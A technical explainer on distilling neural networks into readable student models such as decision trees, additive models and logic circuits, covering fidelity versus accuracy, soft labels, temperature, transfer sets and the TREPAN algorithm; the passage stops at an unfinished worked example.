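# Distilling a neural network into a transparent student model: accuracy, fidelity and how to measure them

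## What a transparent student is and what is asked of it

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually a neural network, a function with thousands or billions of adjustable numbers tuned to fit data. Most students are smaller neural networks that take less computation to run. A transparent student is a model whose whole computation a person can read and trace, such as a small decision tree, a short formula or a small logic circuit. The hope is that such a student will keep much of the network's accuracy.

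A research project from the mid-1990s shows why a transparent student would be useful. The project tested machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset the network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum of the patient's features. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random patient who lived.) *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, recounts why the project still rejected the network. A less accurate system of readable rules had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive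 care, where the treatment was very effective. Using the rule to decide whom to send home would have been dangerous. The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it, but they rejected the network because they could not read it to find out what else was wrong.

Nobody distilled that network, but if the team had, they would have run thousands of patient records through it, recorded its prediction for each, and trained a small decision tree on those predictions instead of on the recorded deaths. The tree might test the patient's age, then a blood marker of kidney function, then asthma. The tree's accuracy is how well its outputs match the true outcomes (who died and who lived). Its fidelity is how well its outputs match the network's, whether or not the network is right. If the network puts asthmatic patients at low risk, a tree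 with high fidelity does the same.

A student's accuracy can be lower or higher than its fidelity. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, measured both as percentages of test examples. On a heart-disease dataset, their trees matched the networks on 94.1% of patients and were right on 81.8%. On a dataset of promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins), the trees matched the networks on only 85.7% of examples but were right on 87.6%. This is possible because, with two classes, exactly one of tree and network is right whenever they disagree. The networks' own accuracy was 90.6%, so the 14.3% of examples on which they disagreed must split into just under 6 percentage points where the trees were right and just under 9 where the networks were.

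### Scores, probabilities and log-odds

A student can copy more than the class the teacher picks, because a classification network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, before it picks one. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose the pneumonia network produces a logit of 1 for survival and −1 for death for one patient. Then *e*¹ is 2.72 and *e*⁻¹ is 0.37, their sum is 3.09, and the probabilities are 0.88 for survival and 0.12 for death.

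The odds of death are 0.12 to 0.88, and the natural logarithm of those odds, the log-odds, is −2. The log-odds always equal the difference between the two logits. Softmax preserves the gap between logits but not their overall level, so adding 5 to both would not change the probabilities. Log-odds matter for readable models because effects can be added on that scale. A formula can add 0.3 for old age and subtract 0.2 for a normal blood test without the probability ever falling below 0 or rising above 1.

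A student trained on the teacher's full set of probabilities is trained on soft labels, whereas a hard label would be the single word "survives". Practitioners often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is the sum over all classes of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the teacher's probability and *q* is the student's, and it is zero only when the probabilities are identical. If a student gives our patient a 0.20 chance of death instead of the teacher's 0.12, the divergence is 0.12 × ln(0.12/0.20) + 0.88 × ln(0.88/0.80), or about 0.023. If a student gives a 0.40 chance of death, the divergence is about 0.19, roughly eight times as large. Both students still classify the patient as a survivor, so counting matching classifications would not reveal this difference.

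The most common measure of fidelity is agreement, the share of inputs on which student and teacher choose the same class. When the teacher's output is a number, such as a risk score, the usual measure is R² to the teacher, the share of the variance in the teacher's output that the student reproduces. An R² of 1 means the student reproduces the teacher's output exactly, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting the teacher's average output.

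R² and agreement can rank students differently, because agreement depends only on whether the student's and teacher's outputs fall on the same side of a cut-off, while R² depends on how far apart they are. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in HFpEF*, a study of drug trials in heart failure, reports both measures for small trees that copy models of how much each patient gains from a drug. The tree for the TOPCAT trial had an R² of 0.665 and an agreement of 78.8%, while the tree for the RELAX trial had a lower R² of 0.540 but a slightly higher agreement of 80.6%.

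### The forms a student can take

In a decision tree, each internal node tests the input, usually by comparing one feature with a threshold, and each leaf holds an answer. The tests along the path from the root to a leaf combine into a rule. One such rule in *ReasonX* (2026) is "if age is above 70 and urea is above 30, the risk is high". When the tree is a student, each leaf can also have its own fidelity score, the estimated probability that the teacher gives the same answer for inputs that reach that leaf. A rule list is a similar model, a series of "if … then … else if …" statements in which the first condition that holds determines the answer. It looks simpler than a tree, but the reader has to remember that each rule applies only when all the conditions above it have failed.

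Formulas add up separate terms to make a prediction. Scoring systems, which add up small whole-number points, are among the easiest models to understand, according to Vidal and Ferry (2026) in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*. A sparse linear formula gives a weight to each of a few features. A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve, so that risk can stay flat up to some age and then climb. Caruana and colleagues later fitted such a model to 14,199 of the pneumonia patients, directly on the outcomes and without a teacher. It has 56 terms, ten of them for pairs of features. Its age curve runs from −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for those aged 85 and over. Asthma has its own term, which shows the same false benefit, so a doctor can see the problem and set the term to zero.

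A soft decision tree assigns probabilities to its branches. In the version that Frosst and Hinton (2017) describe in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, each node computes a weighted sum of all the input features and converts it into a probability of going right. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities. The tree can answer from the single most probable leaf or average over all the leaves. Averaging was marginally more accurate but made the answers much harder to explain. In a tree of depth eight, the most probable leaf depends on a path of eight weighted sums, while the average depends on all 255. Frosst and Hinton therefore used the single leaf. Even then, each of the eight steps may involve every feature, which makes it much harder to read than a test such as "age above 70".

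Logic circuits are the newest of these forms. Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, distil networks into circuits that turn measurements into yes-or-no conditions, pass them through gates such as AND and OR, and count the votes for each class. In their example of a hepatitis C patient, the circuit uses four of the twelve available features and gives "disease" 8 votes and "healthy" 7. The votes for disease trace back to three conditions on liver enzymes: alkaline phosphatase above 40.62, aspartate aminotransferase below 55.09, and gamma-glutamyl transferase below about 36. The verdict was correct, but the last two readings are near normal. A physician would want to know why they count towards disease, and could not have seen that they did from the network alone.

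### Why size matters

All of these forms become hard to read if they grow large enough. A balanced tree with a thousand leaves needs only about ten tests to classify a patient, and anyone with a pencil can follow them. But checking whether the tree ever treats asthma as protective means comparing leaves all over the tree, because the asthma test may appear in hundreds of places, under different combinations of age and blood values. A reader can therefore trace each prediction without understanding the tree as a whole. *Stop comparing spells*, an essay on reasoning in medicine, similarly argues that the computation of a network that predicts sepsis can be traced through its millions of parameters only in a trivial sense, and that the doctor still does not know why a patient got a particular score.

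Researchers have no good direct measure of how well a person understands a model, so they count its parts. Craven and Shavlik acknowledged that comprehensibility is hard to measure, limited their trees to 15 internal nodes, and counted both the nodes and the symbols inside them. Counting only nodes can mislead. Among the trees they trained for comparison on a DNA task, one method averaged 155 nodes and 155 symbols, while another averaged 66 nodes but 455 symbols, because it packed many conditions into each node. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) also uses small size as a stand-in for interpretability. It starts with trees copied from control networks, prunes them one step at a time, and records performance after each cut, which shows how removing each branch affects performance.

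Vidal and Ferry define the task as choosing, from some readable family, the student *g* that minimises *L*(*g*, *h*) + *λR*(*g*), where *h* is the teacher. *L* is small when the student follows the teacher closely, *R* grows with the student's size or complexity, and *λ* sets how much fidelity to give up for a smaller model. The user chooses *λ*, and a sensible value depends on what the student is for.

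### Replacing, describing, discovering

The method comes from two lines of work with different aims. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik queried trained networks to grow trees that people could understand. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) wanted faster models that needed less storage, so they compressed large ensembles, which are groups of models that predict jointly, into small models that could run on devices such as hearing aids. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, named distillation and added the temperature, a number that divides the logits before softmax and so flattens the soft labels. They also wanted models that needed less computation to deploy. In a speech-recognition test, one distilled network classified 60.8% of sound frames correctly, close to the 61.1% of the ten-network ensemble it learned from and well above the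 58.9% of the same network trained without distillation. Frosst and Hinton (2017) combined the two lines of work by training a readable tree on a network's soft labels.

Frosst and Hinton meant their tree to replace the network in use. For that purpose accuracy is the standard, and fidelity is only a means to it. The most important comparison is with the direct baseline, a model of the same form and size as the student, trained on the true outcomes without a teacher. If the baseline does as well as the student, the teacher added nothing. In Suh and Jha's tests on a heart-disease dataset, the best distilled circuit reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) of 86.62%, compared with 83.80% for the teacher and 79.71% for the same kind of circuit trained without a teacher. The best distilled circuit was one of four training variants, and the other three fell short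 of the teacher, so its margin over the teacher calls for some caution. A student can only beat its teacher by disagreeing with it, which is welcome in a replacement but would be a defect in a description of the teacher.

A replacement may also have to meet standards that neither accuracy nor agreement captures. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, distilled a network that switches power grid connections into a decision tree with 100 leaves. The tree chose the teacher's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, compared with 63.3% for a forest of 100 trees with 190,628 nodes in total, so the more readable student was also more faithful in this case. But an operator who lets the tree run the grid must test separately whether it keeps the power on. Similarly, the heart-failure study offers its trees as bedside rules, but their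 agreement with a model cannot establish whether the patients they select do better on the drug.

A student meant to describe its teacher is judged by fidelity, so it must reproduce the teacher's mistakes too. A tree that left out the pneumonia network's asthma pattern would be better for treating patients but would describe the network less accurately. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana's team came to believe that the 1990s network had also learned to treat chest pain and heart disease as signs of lower risk. Nobody had noticed because the rule system that revealed the asthma pattern had no rules about either condition.

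A description also needs to specify which inputs it covers. Vidal and Ferry distinguish faithful copies, which match the teacher on every possible input, from empirical copies, which only have to match it on a finite set. Faithful copies exist for some teachers, such as forests of decision trees, though finding the smallest one is computationally hard. Students of neural networks are nearly always empirical copies. Their fidelity is an average over some population of inputs, called the evaluation distribution, so a figure measured on one hospital's patients may not hold at another hospital.

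The most ambitious purpose of a transparent student is to learn about the world from what the teacher found. Frosst and Hinton looked at the first split of a tree distilled from a network that predicts the winner in the board game Connect 4. It separated games with pieces at the edges from games with pieces in the centre, and they took this as a discovery about the game. *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification* (2026) tested the idea on a problem with a known answer, whether a polynomial has real or complex roots. For quadratics the answer depends on whether *b*²/*ac* reaches 4, and decision trees in the study put the threshold near 4.0. For cubics they found 3.999, where theory again gives 4. These results are less impressive than they look because the trees received the decisive ratio as an input and only had to find the threshold. For polynomials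 of the fifth degree, the study found no interpretable rule.

Discovery requires more than either of the other purposes. The student must follow the teacher, the teacher must have found a real pattern, and the reader must interpret that pattern correctly. In algebra, a proof can settle the last point, but nothing in the pneumonia records could. Even if a tree had matched the network on every patient, and the network had predicted every death in the records, it would still have been false that asthma protects a patient whom the hospital sends home.

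## Querying the teacher: which inputs, which labels, which loss

The builder creates the student's training data by running a set of inputs, called the transfer set, through the teacher. These can be the teacher's own training inputs, real inputs that were not used to train it, or synthetic inputs.

### Old, fresh and synthetic inputs

The teacher's own training data are the easiest inputs to use. They come from the right population and already have true labels, and Hinton and colleagues found that they work well. But a teacher that has partly memorised its training examples is more confident about them than about similar new ones, so a student trained on those outputs learns to match a higher level of confidence than the teacher shows on new data.

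Querying the teacher only on its own training data can make the student much less accurate than querying it on synthetic data. Liu, Fusi and Mackey (2018), in *Teacher-Student Compression with Generative Adversarial Networks*, copied a forest of 500 decision trees, trained to detect Higgs bosons in particle-physics data, into a single tree. A tree fitted directly to the true labels was right 62.1% of the time. Copying the forest's outputs on its training data raised that only to 62.7%, while copying its outputs on synthetic data raised it to 69.6%. A forest is an extreme case because its trees nearly memorise their training examples. Its outputs on those examples are therefore close to the true labels, and copying them adds little. Hinton's group had trained its network with strong safeguards against memorising, which probably explains why reusing training data worked better there. The student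 trees in the Higgs test had no depth limit, and a tree small enough to read might gain less from synthetic data.

Bai, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Rectified Decision Trees*, reuse the training data while avoiding overconfident labels. They split the data into five parts and label each part with a model trained on the other four, so no model labels an example it trained on. They repeat this with five different splits and average the five labels for each example. The method suits a student that will replace the teacher, but is less suitable for one meant to describe it, because the labels come from 25 closely related models rather than the teacher itself.

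Inputs that the teacher wasn't trained on avoid the problem. For the pneumonia network, these could be the records of recent patients, even if nobody knew yet who had survived, since the network supplies the labels. But most projects have already used all their data to train the teacher, and holding some back makes the teacher worse. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, compared students trained on the teacher's training data with students trained on held-back data in an image task. The students trained on the teacher's data were more accurate but less faithful to the teacher, and combining both kinds of data worked best.

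In distillation, the right label for a synthetic input is whatever the teacher outputs, so, as Liu, Fusi and Mackey point out, only the number of queries one can make limits what one can learn about the teacher. Inventing examples is risky in ordinary machine learning, because nobody knows the true label of an invented patient. In their experiments, the synthetic data that improved students made models worse when they were trained on it directly for the original task. *GEAR* (2026) likewise uses synthetic rows only to query the teacher, and uses real data separately to anchor the student.

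### Why a tree needs so many points

Every split in a tree divides the data available for the splits below it. *Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) used 836 people's answers to an 88-question depression questionnaire. A forest predicted the diagnosis from all 88 answers, and the goal was a tree that would ask at most five questions. A full tree has 16 nodes at the fifth level, so the best of the 88 questions would be chosen at each node using only about 52 people's answers, and much of that choice would be luck. Frosst and Hinton point out more generally that the lower parts of a tree overfit unless the training set grows exponentially with the tree's depth.

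Zhou and colleagues generated more points by adding random noise to real records and occasionally moving a categorical answer to a neighbouring category. They wanted enough points that a second batch would produce the same tree. Some splits used the full allowance of 500,000 points, and even then the most common tree appeared in only 86 of 100 runs. Reproducing the tree is difficult because some candidate splits are nearly tied in quality. Random error in a split's estimated quality shrinks with the square root of the number of points, so halving the gap between two candidates quadruples the number of points needed to tell them apart.

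In a simulation by the same researchers, raising the limit from 10,000 to a million points per node barely changed how well the tree matched the forest, but repeated runs produced the same tree much more often. The lower limit is therefore enough for someone who only wants the teacher's outputs, but someone who wants to interpret the tree's first question needs more points.

### Inputs that could not exist

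A program that generates synthetic patients can produce unrealistic ones. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, distinguishes unlikely inputs, such as a 20-year-old with the kidney function of an 85-year-old, from impossible ones, such as a patient aged −3. When Burger added noise to census records, nearly three quarters of the resulting records contained impossible values, even when the noise preserved the correlations between features.

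The teacher returns an output even for a patient aged −3, but nothing in its training determined what that output should be. A small tree trained on such rows may use one of its few splits to copy behaviour that will never matter. The simplest protection is to delete every synthetic row that breaks a known rule, such as one with a negative age or more than 168 working hours in a week. Rows that are merely unlikely will remain, and deleting them too would be a mistake if the student has to cover rare patients.

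Rare combinations of features are a particular worry when the original data are unavailable. *TabKD* (2026) warns that random sampling may never query some of them. For example, if asthma affected the pneumonia network's predictions differently in very old patients, a transfer set with no very old asthmatics could not reveal the difference. To address this, *TabKD* divides each feature into ranges within which the teacher's predictions are consistent, then tries to cover the combinations of those ranges.

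### Hard labels, soft labels and logits

Soft labels keep the teacher's predicted probabilities, which hard labels discard. Burger illustrates the loss with the probabilities 0.51 and 0.99. If these are the teacher's predicted probabilities of death for two patients, both patients get the hard label "dies", and the student is trained without the information that the first prediction was almost even.

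Taking logarithms of the probabilities gives the logits, up to a constant that all the classes share, so logits hold the same information on a different scale. The two patients' log-odds are 0.04 and 4.60. On this scale, going from 0.99 to 0.999 is a bigger step (2.31) than going from 0.51 to 0.90 (2.16). Squared error on logits therefore heavily penalizes a student that fails to separate patients whose predicted probability of death is 0.99 from those at 0.999. This is useful when small risks matter, as they do when a hospital decides whom to send home, but not when the only question is which side of 0.5 a patient falls on.

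With more than two classes, soft labels also rank the classes that the teacher rejects. Hinton's group removed every image of a 3 from a transfer set of handwritten digits. The student could still learn to recognise 3s, because the soft labels for other digits recorded how much each one looked like a 3. It initially missed 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, but recognised 98.6% of them after the researchers raised its built-in tendency to answer "3" by the amount that worked best on the test set. A transfer set with the wrong mix of classes can therefore distort a student's answers even when the soft labels are good.

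Some commercial systems return only the chosen class, so the student has to be trained on hard labels. In other cases the builder has probabilities, but the student's software accepts only classes. The builder can then draw labels at random. *MotherTree* (2026) does this in one of its comparison methods, drawing a label for each training row according to the teacher's probabilities and adding the relabelled rows to the original data. Our first patient would get "dies" in about half of such draws and the second in nearly all of them. The draws are right on average, but in a leaf with 25 patients like the first one, the share labelled "dies" would typically be off by about 0.1.

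### The loss

Suppose the student can output probabilities and the transfer set has true labels. The usual loss, in the form that Suh and Jha use for their logic circuits, is

*L* = *αT*² KL(teacher ‖ student) + (1 − *α*) CE(student, true label)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section, here between the two models' probabilities after both sets of logits are divided by the temperature *T*. CE is the cross-entropy, which for a single true class is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the student gives that class at a temperature of 1. The weight *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher counts relative to the true labels. At *α* = 1 the loss does not use the true labels, which is the only option when the transfer set has none. Some papers write the teacher's term as a cross-entropy too, which adds a quantity that does not depend on the student and so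 does not change training.

Papers differ on which loss term *α* multiplies, so anyone copying a value should check this first. Suh and Jha put it on the teacher's term, as do Liu, Fusi and Mackey, but Stanton and colleagues and Bai and colleagues put it on the true labels. *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2021) puts *α* on the teacher's term and gives 0.1 as a standard value, citing Hinton's group among others. But Hinton's group recommended a much lower weight on the *true-label* term, which in this notation means an *α* close to 1. One of Kim's student networks reached 72.68% accuracy without a teacher. With a teacher and a temperature of 5, it reached 73.53% at *α* = 0.1 and 74.88% at *α* = 1.

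### Where *T*² comes from

Training adjusts the student by following the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each of the student's logits changes. Write *v*ₖ for the teacher's logit for class *k*, *z*ₖ for the student's, and *K* for the number of classes. The softened probabilities are

*p*ₖ = exp(*v*ₖ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*v*ⱼ/*T*)  and  *q*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

The only part of the divergence that depends on the student is −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ, where ln *q*ᵢ = *z*ᵢ/*T* − ln Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*). The derivative of *z*ᵢ/*T* with respect to *z*ₖ is 1/*T* when *i* = *k* and zero otherwise. The derivative of the logarithm of the sum is *q*ₖ/*T*. Since the *p*ᵢ add up to 1, this gives

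∂KL/∂*z*ₖ = (*q*ₖ − *p*ₖ)/*T*

That accounts for one factor of 1/*T*. The other comes from the difference *q*ₖ − *p*ₖ, which shrinks as softening pushes both models towards equal probabilities. When *T* is large compared with the logits, exp(*x*) is close to 1 + *x*, and so *q*ₖ is close to 1/*K* + (*z*ₖ − *z̄*)/(*KT*), where *z̄* is the average of the student's logits. The same holds for the teacher, with average *v̄*. Subtracting one from the other gives

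∂KL/∂*z*ₖ ≈ [(*z*ₖ − *z̄*) − (*v*ₖ − *v̄*)] / (*KT*²)

Multiplying the teacher's part of the loss by *T*² keeps its influence from shrinking as the temperature rises. Without this factor, raising the temperature from 10 to 20 would cut the teacher's influence to about a quarter while the true labels kept theirs, so tuning the temperature would unintentionally change the balance between them. *REDistill* (2026) gives the same reason for keeping the factor in current training code. The correction is exact only in the limit of high temperature, so some of the effect remains at ordinary temperatures.

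The expression in square brackets is also what one gets by differentiating a squared error. As *T* grows, the teacher's term approaches

*T*² KL → (1/2*K*) Σₖ [(*z*ₖ − *z̄*) − (*v*ₖ − *v̄*)]²

At high temperature, the distillation loss becomes the squared error between the student's and teacher's logits, except that adding the same number to all of the student's logits doesn't change it. Hinton's group derived a simpler version by assuming that each model's logits average zero, and Kim and colleagues removed that assumption. In their image tests, squared error on the raw logits, which does penalise such a shift, beat the high-temperature limit by 0.03 to 0.45 percentage points, so the penalty did no harm to those networks. A small tree has less capacity, so it is safer to subtract the average from the teacher's logits before fitting one, because no prediction depends on that average.

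### One patient at two temperatures

Suppose a network assigns pneumonia patients to home, a ward or intensive care. For one patient, its logits for these options are 5, −1 and −4, while a student's are 5, −4 and −1. Both rank home first, but the student reverses the order of the other two.

| | Teacher, *T* = 1 | Student, *T* = 1 | Teacher, *T* = 4 | Student, *T* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0.9974 | 0.9974 | 0.753 | 0.753 |
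| Ward | 0.0025 | 0.0001 | 0.168 | 0.079 |
| Intensive care | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 0.079 | 0.168 |

At *T* = 1 the divergence is 0.0070, which does little to correct the student's mistake. At *T* = 4 the divergence is 0.0665, and multiplying by *T*² = 16 makes it 1.06. If home is the correct answer, the cross-entropy with the true label is 0.0026 in both cases. With *α* = 0.9, the full loss is 0.0066 at *T* = 1 and 0.96 at *T* = 4. At very high temperatures the teacher's term approaches 3, which is the squared error of the logits (0 + 9 + 9) divided by 2*K* = 6.

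Too high a temperature can hurt the student, because it makes the student copy differences among the teacher's very negative logits, which may be noise since the teacher's training hardly constrains them. In experiments by Hinton's group, a student network with 30 units per layer did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4, while students with 300 or more units per layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8. Transparent students are usually small, so moderate temperatures are a sensible place to start. No theory yet predicts the exact value, and according to *A Unified Revisit of Temperature in Classification-Based Knowledge Distillation* (2026), researchers have mostly tried several and kept the best.

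Two other numbers are also called temperature. *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) distinguishes the distillation temperature, which applies to both models, from a calibration temperature, which divides only the teacher's logits to correct overconfidence. Calibrating first can help if the student is meant to replace the teacher, but if the student is meant to describe the teacher, calibration changes the probabilities it is supposed to reproduce. Suh and Jha use another temperature to turn their circuits' vote counts into logits, and they tune it separately from *T*. The finished student runs at a temperature of 1, whatever the distillation temperature.

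### Students that cannot use this loss

Gradient-based training can minimize the loss directly if the student's logits change smoothly with its parameters, as they do in weighted formulas, additive models and soft decision trees. To train logic circuits this way, Suh and Jha replace each gate with a smooth mixture of possible gates, then convert each mixture to a single gate after training.

An ordinary decision tree has no such parameters. The usual algorithm compares possible splits, keeps the best one and moves to the next node. The solution is to use the teacher's outputs as regression targets, numbers for the tree to predict. Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018), in *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, recorded a network's logits for all ten handwritten digits and grew one tree to predict them together. Each split reduces the squared error, each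 leaf stores the average logits of its examples, and softmax turns those averages into probabilities. With ten levels, the tree classified 86.55% of test images correctly, compared with 84.50% for the best tree of that depth trained directly on the true labels and 99.25% for the network.

A tree can also predict the probabilities themselves instead of their log-odds, which changes its answers. Suppose our patients with probabilities 0.51 and 0.99 end up in the same leaf. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.75. Averaging their log-odds gives 2.32, which corresponds to a probability of 0.91. Averaging their hard labels gives 1. If the leaf's number should be the teacher's average risk estimate, the builder should fit probabilities.

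Bai and colleagues keep the classification tree but change how it scores a split. A common score is the Gini impurity, the chance that two random draws from a node belong to different classes. They compute it from the average of the soft labels in the node instead of from counts of hard labels. This allows finer comparisons, since ten hard labels from two classes can produce only 11 different mixtures. With Gini impurity, the method ranks splits exactly as a regression tree fitted to the same soft labels would, so standard regression-tree software is enough. Both scores improve as the average probabilities in the child nodes move further from even, and the remaining terms are the same for every split.

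The student can also learn from the true labels. Bai and colleagues take a weighted average of the soft label and the true label, which they write as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Frosst and Hinton trained their soft tree on a similar average. At a temperature of 1, averaging the labels is equivalent to taking a weighted sum of the losses on the two labels, because cross-entropy is linear in the target. At higher temperatures the two methods differ, and Hinton's group found that combining the losses worked better for networks.

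### Keep the test inputs out

Adding the test inputs to the transfer set makes the test scores unreliable, even if the teacher labels them and their true outcomes are withheld. The student is then fitted to the teacher's answers on the same inputs used to measure its fidelity. Its accuracy score is affected too, because a good teacher's answers mostly match the true outcomes.

It is safest to set the test rows aside before training the teacher and not use them until the student is finished. Leaks are easy to miss. Adding noise to a test patient's record produces a near-copy of that record, and a generator fitted to the whole dataset may reproduce test rows. Choosing *α*, the temperature or the tree size by test score also leaks test information, so those choices need a separate validation set. Duplicates can also be hard to spot when they are formatted differently. *MotherTree* reports that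 two public collections of benchmark datasets share four datasets, some with the rows in a different order or a column coded in reverse.

Synthetic points also need separate training and test sets. Burger fitted each student to 3,000 synthetic points and scored it on 4,500 others drawn independently. This prevents the student from scoring well by memorising, but the score still measures fidelity only on synthetic points. Measuring fidelity on real patients requires data from patients who were not used to train either the teacher or the student.

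## Fitting a decision tree to the teacher

Any standard tree-growing program can fit a student to a table of inputs and teacher outputs, but each split leaves fewer rows for the next one, so tests lower in the tree are chosen using little data. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik solved this problem with TREPAN, an algorithm that queries the teacher on new inputs at every node as the tree grows.

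### How TREPAN grows a tree

TREPAN first replaces the true labels of the training data with the network's classifications. It then keeps a queue of unfinished nodes and always expands the one with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity)

Reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already matches the network. A node that receives 40% of inputs and matches the network on 95% of them scores 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02. A node that receives 10% and matches on 70% scores 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03, so TREPAN expands it first. The order matters because the user limits the tree's size, and an algorithm that finished one branch before starting the next could reach that limit before expanding the others.

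Before choosing a test for a node, TREPAN makes sure it has enough points there, at least 1,000 in the published experiments. If only 30 training patients reach a node in a pneumonia tree, it generates 970 more and queries the network on them. The generated patients must satisfy every test on the path from the root, such as "age above 70" and "urea above 30".

TREPAN draws each feature's value separately from that feature's distribution in the training data, so it ignores correlations between features. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) describes a fuller version of the algorithm that partly corrects this. If a statistical test shows that the distributions at a node differ significantly from those higher up the tree, the algorithm re-estimates them from the training examples that reach the node. Below "age above 70", for example, the generated patients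 then have the kidney function of old people. If too few examples reach the node to show a difference, the algorithm keeps the earlier estimate.

### Tests that count conditions

Many TREPAN nodes use an *m*-of-*n* test, which an input passes if it meets at least *m* of *n* listed conditions. For example, a test might require at least two of age above 70, urea above 30 and low blood pressure. An ordinary tree needs five single-feature tests to express this rule. TREPAN starts from the best single test and tries adding conditions one at a time. Each addition either leaves *m* unchanged, which makes the test easier to pass, or raises *m* by one, which makes it harder. Craven accepts an addition only if it significantly changes how the test divides the points, because a long search would otherwise add conditions that help only by chance.

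These tests make it harder to draw new points, because an input can pass one in several ways. In Craven's worked example, an input must have *x*₁ above 0.4 and meet at least one of two conditions, "*x*₁ below 0.6" and "*x*₂ true". Given the first requirement, these conditions have probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2. The algorithm picks one of them to enforce, with probabilities of 2/5 and 3/5, and draws everything else at random. This distorts the sample slightly, because 40% of the inputs meet both conditions when the correct share is 25%. Drawing inputs freely and discarding those that fail the test gives the right mixture but wastes some draws.

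### When TREPAN stops

TREPAN turns a node into a leaf when it is confident that nearly all inputs there get the same class from the network. If every point so far has the same class, the number of points it needs is

*n* = *z*²(1 − *ε*)/*ε*

where *ε* is the share of exceptions it tolerates and *z* depends on the confidence required. For 95% confidence and *ε* = 0.05, *z* is 1.645 and *n* is 52. A small group can therefore disappear into a leaf. If the network gives a different class to 2% of the patients at a node, perhaps those with asthma, 52 random draws will miss all of them about 35% of the time.

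TREPAN also stops growing the tree when it reaches the size limit. Because it adds one node at a time, it produces a series of progressively larger trees. A user with separate validation data can keep the one with the highest fidelity. Finally, TREPAN merges any branches whose leaves all predict the same class, which makes the tree smaller without changing its output.

### What TREPAN achieved

Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that grew trees from the true labels. Accuracy and fidelity are percentages of test examples, and the last two columns show the number of internal nodes.

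| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 nodes | TREPAN nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 20.1 | 11.2 |

The *m*-of-*n* tests alone do not explain the gains in accuracy. TREPAN also beat ID2-of-3, a program that used such tests but learned from the true labels, by 7.2 points on heart disease, 4.1 on promoters, 3.0 on votes and 0.5 on protein-coding DNA. Its lead was widest on heart disease, the smallest dataset (303 patients), and narrowest on protein-coding DNA, the largest (20,000 examples). We would expect this pattern if the extra queries helped by making up for scarce data, but four datasets are too few to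 establish that.

The fidelity figures look less impressive when compared with those of a tree trained without a teacher. On protein-coding DNA, such a tree, built with C4.5, was wrong on 9.7% of examples and the network on 5.9%. They can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they agreed on at least 84.4% of examples, while TREPAN's tree agreed with the network on 92.4%. The networks were also tiny by today's standards, with a single hidden layer of at most 40 units.

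### Fitting all the classes at once

TREPAN uses only the network's predicted class. A regression tree can instead fit the logits of all the classes together, as Liu and colleagues did for handwritten digits. A single tree gives the reader one set of tests, and it captures connections between classes that ten separate trees, one per digit, would miss, such as the tendency of images that look like a 3 to look somewhat like an 8.

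The reported gains over ordinary trees of the same depth are about 1 to 5 percentage points. The upper end comes from comparing the student with the weaker of two ordinary trees, which used different splitting criteria. Compared with the better tree, the student was 1.2 to 2.7 points ahead on digits and 0.8 to 3.2 points ahead on Connect 4 at depths 6 to 10. With no depth limit, it was ahead by 0.9 points on digits and 1.5 on Connect 4.

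Even these students were much less accurate than their teachers. On Connect 4, the student of depth 6 predicted 69.4% of outcomes correctly, compared with 65.8% for always predicting a win for the first player. A student of depth 10 reached 73.4%, but a tree that deep can have up to 1,024 leaves. Liu and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results support using such a tree to replace the network but don't show how well it describes the network.

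### One split worked by hand

Suppose a network gives six pneumonia patients the following probabilities of death.

| Age | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
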